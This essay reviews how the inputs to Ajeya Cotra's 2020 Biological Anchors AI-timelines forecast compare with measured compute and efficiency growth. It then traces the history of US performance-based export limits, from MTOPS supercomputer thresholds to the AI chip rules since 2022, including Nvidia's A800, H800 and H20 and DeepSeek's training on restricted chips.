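An error in a yearly efficiency rate compounds, so it most distorts forecasts that span decades. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used such a rate in her 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, to estimate when a developer could afford to train a world-changing AI model. She warned in the post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that many of the numbers were still in flux. People working on AI governance were already using the results by 2022, according to a guide that Epoch AI published that year. Enough time has now passed to check several of the inputs.

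### How Biological Anchors reached a date

Cotra defined a transformative model as one that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and in what year someone could afford that much.

The human brain was the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra looked for ways to estimate the compute used to "train" it. She chose six estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

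| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median compute needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-sized network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
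| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

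The neural network anchors multiply three quantities: the compute a brain-sized network uses per second of experience, the number of training examples it needs, and the seconds of experience in each example. Cotra called the third quantity the horizon length. It is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, since plausible values ran from one second to a billion seconds.

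Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

If g is the yearly growth in effective compute, C₀ the compute of the largest run today and R the requirement, the waiting time is:

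t = ln(R / C₀) / ln g

Under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, g is about 2.4, the product of 1.32 for price, 1.41 for spending and about 1.3 for efficiency. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If R is the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, t is 30 years, which gives a date of 2050. This calculation leaves out the faster growth in spending she expected before 2025 and the limits she set on later growth. Her full model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she chose 2050 as her median.

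### Which inputs were wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He took his numbers from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | About 1.3 |
| Spending on the largest run | About 2.2 | 1.4 | About 2.5 |
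| Training compute | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.8 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

Cotra was right about the price of compute and nearly right about how fast spending would grow up to 2025, but her dollar figures were somewhat high. She expected an $80 million run by the end of 2021, whereas Epoch AI put GPT-4, trained in 2022, at about $50 million. Her forecast of a $1 billion run in 2025 also looks too high if Epoch AI's example of $200 million for a model like GPT-4.5 is about right. Some of the remaining gap in training compute comes from the length of training runs, which she left out.

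She was much less accurate on efficiency, which improved by 200% a year when she had assumed 30%. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about 80% of her underestimate of effective compute if the measured rates are compared with her assumptions for 2020 to 2025, and 56% if they are compared with her later ones.

Alexander says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, the same rate he gives for measured growth in training compute alone. That figure roughly matches her expectations up to 2025 but is too high for the decades after that. Her date depended mostly on those later decades, so 2.4 is the better number to compare with 10.7.

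The formula shows how much each error moved the date. All four rows below start from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and use the medium-horizon anchor.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.4-fold | 2050 |
| Measured training compute, Cotra's efficiency | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| Cotra's training compute, measured efficiency | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
| Measured rates for both | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

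The second row exaggerates the error in training compute because the baseline applies her slower post-2025 spending growth to the whole period. The 2031 result is a projection that assumes the measured rates continue. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a run that cost $200 million in 2025 would cost about $50 billion in 2031.

In his 2023 model, Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to Cotra's framework, in which AI systems take over part of AI research, speeding up the growth of effective compute. According to Alexander, this brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also predicted a fast transition. According to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

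Crox changed two inputs to Davidson's model. Faster growth rates moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP moved it to 2030 or earlier. Crox made that cut because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he admitted that this was hard to ground in data. Alexander reports that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, and takes this as a sign that the method was sound, but about half the change in the date comes from Crox's judgement about the 2024 systems.

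### Why the efficiency rate was too low

Cotra acknowledged the weakness, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper in which Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI studied six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They trained each one until it performed as well as AlexNet, the model from 2012, and recorded the compute used. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year.

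Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had worked directly on image benchmarks, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with the size of the adjustment, and some to adjust the other way.

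The adjustment, which lowered the rate from 1.7 to 1.3, explains about a third of her error on a logarithmic scale. The rest, from 1.7 to 3.0, came from the data. Alexander blames the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. The trend was also based on only six models. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for image classification had halved every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold improvement each year. A better estimate from the same field would therefore have brought Cotra most of the way to the measured rate.

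The leading models after 2020 were still transformers, so the forecast's error did not come from a new architecture. An older change of architecture may have contributed, because the 3-fold rate includes the move from LSTMs to transformers, whose benefits probably grew with scale. The image classifiers in Cotra's source had gone through no such change. A forecaster can therefore go wrong by applying an efficiency rate from one field to another where a recent architecture is still producing efficiency gains.

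Cotra's figure of 30% a year matches Byrnes's estimate of how fast the core learning algorithm has improved since 2018. If he is right, her figure was reasonable for algorithms in the narrow sense, and she mainly missed the gains from better data. Her date would still have been wrong, because better data also reduces the compute needed.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that efficiency would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that her model was overconfident because it treated the halving time for prices and the rate of efficiency gains as single fixed values rather than distributions that could change over time.

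Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but fixed growth rates. At those rates, a developer could afford a transformative model by 2030 only if it required less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, the median of the lifetime anchor, to which she gave a weight of 5%. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would make requirements of up to 2 × 10³³ FLOP affordable by 2030, which covers the medians of three anchors with a combined weight of 30%. If Cotra had allowed even a modest chance of such growth, her probability for 2030 would have been well above 8%.

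The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed the same fragility, arguing that a model with many parts could depend on one or two numbers that were little more than guesses. He thought the crucial one was the falling price of chips and mentioned efficiency only briefly. Cotra had given readers tools for changing her inputs, but her own range of dates was still too narrow.

Cotra's errors in the growth rates mostly ran in the same direction and compounded every year. After six years, the gap between 1.3-fold and 3-fold annual growth in efficiency amounts to a factor of 150. Estimates built from many rough guesses are often defended on the grounds that independent errors partly cancel, but that defence works poorly here. If five factors are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. If all five are wrong in the same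 direction, it is wrong by a factor of 32.

### Other forecasts

Extrapolating from OpenAI's 2018 analysis would have led to the opposite mistake. *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI presented this as a measured trend, not a dated prediction, but readers could easily extrapolate it. From GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, the trend would have reached about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, roughly a thousand times more than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests.

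Epoch AI found that OpenAI's growth figure was too high and that the trend was probably breaking when OpenAI published the figure. Cost alone would have ended the trend. With compute per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, spending would have had to grow almost ninefold a year. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, so a run on the same trend in 2026 would have cost some $2 trillion.

During its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, about several of Cotra's inputs. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, by someone who later worked with the institute, compares the answers. GPT-4's estimated cost of $50 million had already exceeded the superforecasters' prediction for the most expensive training run of 2024. According to a commenter, their median prediction for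 2030 was about $100 million.

The superforecasters answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before anyone outside OpenAI knew much about GPT-4, which partly excuses their errors. But Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, which showed how much money was available. The post favors Cotra's forecasts on chip prices and spending, and the superforecasters' on efficiency. Its own best guess was that the compute needed for a given result would halve every 1.3 to 2.3 years, still much slower than the measured rate of a halving about every 7.6 months.

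*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that these inputs moved the median date in Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected so little growth in spending. According to the same post, the model with these inputs gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They evidently doubted that compute was the right basis for a forecast, or thought transformative AI required much more of it than Cotra did.

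Regulators can use forecasts of how many models will pass a legal threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. It also predicted that the number of new models over each fixed threshold would grow every year. A threshold that stayed at one-tenth of the largest training run's compute would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. In the same year, Epoch AI released an interactive tool for making such projections under different assumptions.

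Nobody can check the accuracy of these ranges until 2028, and missing compute figures may make that hard even then. If more developers build better models with less training compute, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, fewer models than predicted will cross 10²⁶ FLOP, and the number that do will be a poor measure of how many models are dangerous.

Some newer forecasts estimate the compute requirement without reference to the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that revised its dates in 2026, predicts when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the effective compute this would require from time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. Forecasters can update this estimate whenever METR tests a new model, which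 was never possible with the evolution anchor. The forecast still assumes a stable link between effective compute and the length of task a model can handle, and a new training method could change that link.

### Would a new paradigm void the calculation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that forecasters cannot infer how much compute a machine would need from how much a brain uses, because the machine would work by a different method. He also expected the decisive method to be one that nobody had yet invented, so extrapolating from the methods of 2020 would estimate the compute needed for a method that developers would never use. Alexander compares this to aeroplanes, which engineers could build by 1920 but could not have built with the methods of 1900, however much effort they spent.

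Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra's median. Even if existing methods would take until the 2050s, he thought somebody would probably find a better method first, because many researchers were looking for new paradigms.

Cotra had partly allowed for this. Her report distinguished steady gains from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. She also thought her model understated the probability of transformative AI at later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to build it that didn't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how soon a new paradigm would come and how much difference it would make.

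In his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander considered the reply that a new method is just more algorithmic progress, which the forecasting model already includes. The reply is right if the new method reduces the compute needed for a result that existing methods could also reach. It fails if existing methods would level off before reaching the result, however much compute they used, since no yearly rate of progress can include such a gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers doesn't show which case is typical, because nobody has trained an LSTM at modern scale.

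Alexander thinks no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by 2026. Scaling laws had mostly held, and progress had been smooth on most measures. He counts two breaks in the trends. The largest training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. METR's time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, when developers learned to make models reason for longer. Alexander considers the second break real but too small to count as a new paradigm, and thinks it had little to do with Cotra's error because she wasn't forecasting time horizons.

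Critics of the retrospective reply that long reasoning is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. It let OpenAI improve on GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so it changed the relation between compute and capability that Cotra relied on. Others answer that running a model for longer soon costs more than paying a person, which limits how much training it can replace.

If longer inference reduces the training compute needed by a factor of ten, the date in a forecast that covers more than eleven orders of magnitude moves by 2.6 years at Cotra's long-run growth rates and by one year at the measured rates. Even the thousandfold reduction in Ord's example would move it by less than eight years at Cotra's rates. A tenfold reduction matters far more to a legal threshold, because the threshold's whole margin may be tenfold.

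In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to the most dangerous kind of AI. He expects it to come from a new learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He argues that because a brain learns language, science and long-term planning from one lifetime of experience, a machine using a similar algorithm could do the same with modest hardware. Once researchers understood the algorithm, they might need little further work to turn a system that seemed unimpressive into one far beyond human ability. A small group with an ordinary budget could then build such a system, and monitoring only large training runs would not detect it.

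Cotra's lifetime anchor is the closest of her anchors to this view. She gave it little weight because engineers' designs usually do worse than nature's on the measures that matter. Also, if so little compute were enough, some training runs would already have been big enough to have a fair chance of success, and companies would have been neglecting an enormous profit. These objections count against reaching general intelligence with that little compute using the methods of 2020, but they count less against Byrnes, who claims that the necessary method is still missing.

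A better reply to Byrnes is that the next paradigm may resemble the transformer and need a great deal of compute before it becomes dangerous. Researchers may also need large experiments to find it, even if the finished method takes little compute to run. Both replies rely largely on evidence from one family of methods. The brain, Byrnes's example, shows that at least one general learning method runs on little energy, but it does not show how much searching people would need to do to find it.

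Six years without a new paradigm is weak evidence about how often such shifts happen. If they come at random, once every 15 years on average, the chance of seeing none in six years is e^(−6/15), or 67%. Even if they come every six years on average, the chance is 37%. The record since 2020 counts against forecasts of an almost immediate shift, but it is too short to show whether planners should expect one before 2040.

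### Judging forecasts before their end dates

Alexander concluded that Cotra's forecast was twenty years too late by comparing it with other forecasts. Most people in the debate now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by the time of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). But 2050 hasn't arrived, and no one has built a transformative model. The record so far is therefore a test of how fast effective compute has grown, and hardly a test of how much compute a transformative model needs.

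Yet the compute requirement may matter most. One commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* called it by far the most important input, and the most subjective. He kept all of Cotra's other numbers, used a distribution for the requirement that he found reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. A forecaster can therefore reach the date that now seems right by keeping Cotra's requirement and assuming faster growth, or by keeping her growth rates and assuming a much lower requirement. Nothing observed since 2020 rules out either explanation.

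Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the result, though he allows that this may have been luck. A sensible average doesn't show that the estimates in it were sound, and the evolution anchor in particular depends on a guess about how much ancient worms computed.

The lifetime anchor is the only one that developers may already have passed, and whether they have depends on how fast efficiency has improved. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods of 2020. That is above Cotra's median of 10²⁸, and no transformative model has resulted, so the anchor would have failed. At Byrnes's slower rate for the core algorithm, the same run is equivalent to only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the anchor remains untested.

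Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended a more cautious use of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so the year someone can afford it is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI arrives by any route. Nothing since 2020 contradicts 2050 as such a limit. People who took 2050 as the expected date and planned for thirty years of preparation have much more to revise.

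The forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Davidson built on Cotra's framework, Crox updated Davidson's model, and the superforecasters answered questions chosen to fit Cotra's inputs. Epoch AI supplied most of the data for judging them all. Even a clear outcome would be only moderate evidence for one forecaster over another. If a developer trained a transformative model before 2030, that would favour a forecaster who had given it a 50% chance over Cotra, who gave it 8%, by a factor of about six.

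## Export limits on computers and chips since the 1990s

A legal limit based on the wrong growth rate for computer performance stops covering the machines that officials meant it to cover. The United States has used performance numbers to limit exports of supercomputers since the early 1990s and of AI chips since 2022. The two cases show how such numbers go out of date and how long officials take to replace them.

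### Supercomputers and MTOPS

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began rating computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated the rating from a machine's design and needed a licence to sell machines rated above a set limit to certain countries. The controls were meant to keep powerful computers from foreign weapons designers and military planners. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes the controls before the 1990s as fairly simple, because only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them.

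The MTOPS rating was a theoretical peak that depended mostly on the processor's clock speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists factors the rating left out, including how long a machine took to fetch data from memory and the quality of the links between its processors. In December 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They thought MTOPS still worked for a single processor, but advised the government to re-examine any such measure every two years.

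From 1996 the limit varied by destination. The later rows below give the limits for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there faced a lower limit until August 2000.

| Date | Highest rating exporters could sell without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
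| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced; in force from March) | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, and the last five increases came within two and a half years. Officials set it slightly above the performance of the computers that manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000.

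U.S. officials chose a limit of 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) because they expected ten companies to start selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it and had not formally studied the market.

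A limit set this way follows the market, regardless of what a foreign buyer could do with the machines. Since 1998 the law had required the president to report on all military uses of computers up to each new limit. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses at or below 28,000 MTOPS. Of those 172 uses, 47 had run on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase had just opened to civilian buyers, and these calculations remained just as useful to a weapons programme after the machines became common.

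### The Stanford study

Officials based the 1996 limits largely on Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. The team concluded that computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those rated up to 7,000 would be by 1997. They considered a machine's size, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many existed and who sold them. They argued that two years after a machine went on open sale, its maker might no longer know where older units had gone.

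GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The Stanford team had said tracking machines cost too much, but had not estimated the cost. They suggested that tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand. They also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers, although this was part of their assignment. The principal author said the government had too little data for such an assessment.

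GAO's own inquiry gave some reason to think control was still possible. Subsidiaries of American firms dominated the foreign market and had to follow American rules, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. GAO concluded that China, Russia and the other countries in their group could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. It also found no evidence that any of them had secretly upgraded an American machine past the limit. By then the government had relaxed the rules, and the number of licences it issued had fallen from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

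GAO was right that the evidence was thin. But the Stanford team had also warned that buyers could link ordinary computers together, which proved the more serious problem. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), set out three conditions for an effective control: some important security problem must require powerful computers, a country of concern must have the skill to work on it, and the computers must have features that officials can control. The team judged hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past", because few military uses clearly met all three conditions. Sastry and colleagues' later conditions for controlling AI compute are similar but leave out the buyer's skill.

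### Clusters of ordinary computers

A cluster is a set of separate computers that use a network and shared software to work on parts of one problem at the same time. A buyer could import many machines below the MTOPS limit without a licence and connect them after delivery. In December 2000 GAO reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that had taken effect in August. One cluster in the report was at a research centre in India, a country subject to the limit.

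GAO called the whole system ineffective. Officials could no longer use one machine's rating to judge how much computing power a buyer could assemble, because buyers could link machines into clusters. Raising the limit to 70,000 would have matched the best clusters of 2000, but builders could keep adding machines. Officials also couldn't calculate a cluster's power by multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because the computers in a cluster spend time dividing up the work and exchanging results.

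GAO listed twelve alternatives, including several other ways to measure a computer. Officials could count processors, but the industry did not agree on what counted as a processor. They could base the limit on a standard test program, but computer designers might find ways around it. They could control the switches and cards that connect computers, but factories all over the world made them. The Commerce Department's technical advisers had examined three of the alternatives, none of which dealt with clusters.

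The limit still had some effect. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that clusters of ordinary parts performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. If that ratio holds for machines with equal ratings, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster did no more useful work than a purpose-built machine rated at about 23,000, which was below the limit. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, but running the cluster took a lot of skilled labour. Some calculations could not be split up, and some battlefield tasks needed answers faster than a cluster could supply.

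American departments disagreed about how much clusters weakened export limits. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made supercomputers impossible to control. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. GAO made a similar point when it criticised the 190,000 limit, which would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. GAO had called the control system ineffective in 2000, but it still thought that a country gained something when the limit rose. These positions are compatible if the limit couldn't keep computing power from a determined government but did make it slower and more expensive to obtain.

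### Weighted teraflops

The United States replaced MTOPS with a new formula in April 2006, after agreeing on it with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS had not kept up with changes in computer design. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly for video and sound, so it overstated their performance on scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

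The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Officials multiply the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of adjusted operations per second. Officials set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

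The Bureau had considered formulas that included the speed of memory or of the links between processors, but these were hard to define or required manufacturers to disclose more confidential data. The new formula therefore ranked individual machines better but did not deal directly with clusters. When officials chose the limit, they took account of the large clusters that Chinese groups had already built. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented how they arrived at 0.75. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, all but one could now go to countries such as China without a licence.

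In 2006, the government was worried about scientific computing, so it made sense for its performance measure to leave out arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. AI training later came to rely on that arithmetic. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but fewer than 20 trillion on 64-bit numbers, so a measure built around 64-bit arithmetic would leave out most of what makes such a chip useful for AI.

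### AI chips after October 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a separate limit for AI chips. Each chip's score was its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations per second, so its score stays the same. Exporters needed a licence to sell a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

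A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by designing a chip that failed one of them. Within weeks Nvidia offered the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it also slowed the links on the more powerful H100 to make the H800. The H800 scored more than three times the 4,800 limit, but its links were slow enough for Nvidia to sell it in China without a licence.

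The Bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition about links, so that any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also set lower limits for chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer might otherwise combine many small, dense chips to get the same computing power. This was the cluster problem again, and the new rule solved only part of it, because a buyer could still combine larger numbers of less dense chips.

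Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new, lower limits of 2,400. The table uses rounded figures from Nvidia's published specifications for the main data-centre version of each chip.

| Chip | Score | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
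| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's calculating speed but faster memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, matters a great deal for inference. To produce one token for one user, a chip must read every active parameter but performs only about two operations on each. If a model has 40 billion parameters, all active and stored at one byte each, the chip must read 40 gigabytes per token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits an H100 to about 84 tokens a second and an H20 to 100.

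This advantage shrinks when a server answers many users at once, because it reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so calculating speed matters more. The H100 is also much faster at reading long prompts and at training. Still, the 2023 rule was based on the property that mattered most for training, shortly before reasoning models increased the demand for inference.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. In July Nvidia said it expected to receive licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, so American policy was no longer the only limit on sales.

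In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25% share. The Bureau put this into a rule in January 2026. Officials would now review applications case by case, where they had previously presumed refusal, for chips that scored below 21,000 and had less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Every chip in the table meets both conditions. The rule now took memory bandwidth into account, but set the limit well above the H20's. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres addresses a different gap. Customers who rent capacity, like the builders of clusters, can obtain a lot of computing power without importing any controlled machine.

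### How DeepSeek used the H800

DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 describes in detail how the company trained the model on the H800, a chip designed to fit an export limit. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The chips exchanged data at about 160 GB/s in each direction within a server, and at about 50 GB/s between servers. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different chips, so every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Without special measures, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating.

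DeepSeek's engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crossed the slow network once to reach each server, then travelled over faster internal links to the right chips. They also wrote a training schedule, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one part of the data while it exchanges another. They assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to managing this traffic. They did most of the large multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and run faster than 16-bit ones. In tests on smaller models, using 8-bit numbers changed the loss by less than 0.25%.

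Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, enough for about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the H800's rated 16-bit speed. The model needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as calculated earlier from its active parameters. DeepSeek got about 35% of the rated speed, within the 30% to 55% that large training runs usually achieved. This figure somewhat overstates how well DeepSeek used its chips, since their 8-bit speed is twice as high. Still, slower links did not stop the company from using its chips about as well as developers with unrestricted ones.

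It is uncertain how much of this engineering was a response to the export limit. Nvidia had slowed only the links inside each server, but the slowest links in DeepSeek's system were between servers, and a cluster of H100s would also have had those. Faster links inside the servers would have made the task easier, but any developer training such a model across many servers has a reason to reduce traffic between them. The 2022 rule probably made these methods more useful to DeepSeek but was not the only reason to develop them.

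The 2023 revision also did not affect H800s already in China. DeepSeek published its results in December 2024, more than a year after Nvidia first needed a licence to sell the chip there.

### Did the limits raise costs?

Defenders of chip limits can accept all of this and still argue that the rules made AI development in China more expensive. The H20 is good evidence of this for training, because matching the calculating speed of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, which need more electricity, space and links between them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

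The evidence is weaker for the H800. DeepSeek had to write its own communication software and devote about 15% of each chip's processing units to data traffic, but an H100 user would have had to do some of this too. Once DeepSeek published its methods, other companies could adopt them without repeating all the work.

An export limit that raises costs can still help preserve a lead when some buyers evade it, since even a year's delay is useful. But it can't guard against a fixed danger once a single developer gets past it.

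### Comparing the two cases

In both cases officials measured single components, although they cared about what a buyer could do with many of them. MTOPS did not account for clusters, and the 2022 chip rule exempted a chip with slow links even though software could partly make up for them. The 2023 rule also left out memory bandwidth. Experts had already suggested including memory and interconnect in the computer formula after 1999, but officials rejected this because such properties were hard to define and measure.

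Scientists built clusters because they were cheap, and the trouble this caused for export controls was a side effect, whereas Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit the published limits. Computer industry representatives had told GAO in 2000 that designers could defeat the purpose of any fixed test. A chip company has a strong reason to design around a limit that would otherwise stop it from selling to a large customer base.

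Officials revised the chip rules much faster than the earlier computer rules. A classified government study warned in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the computer controls by the end of the decade, and the Stanford team mentioned clusters in 1995. GAO called for an expert panel in 2000, and Commerce convened one in 2004. The new formula replaced MTOPS in 2006, more than five years after GAO had declared it outdated and about eleven years after the Stanford study.

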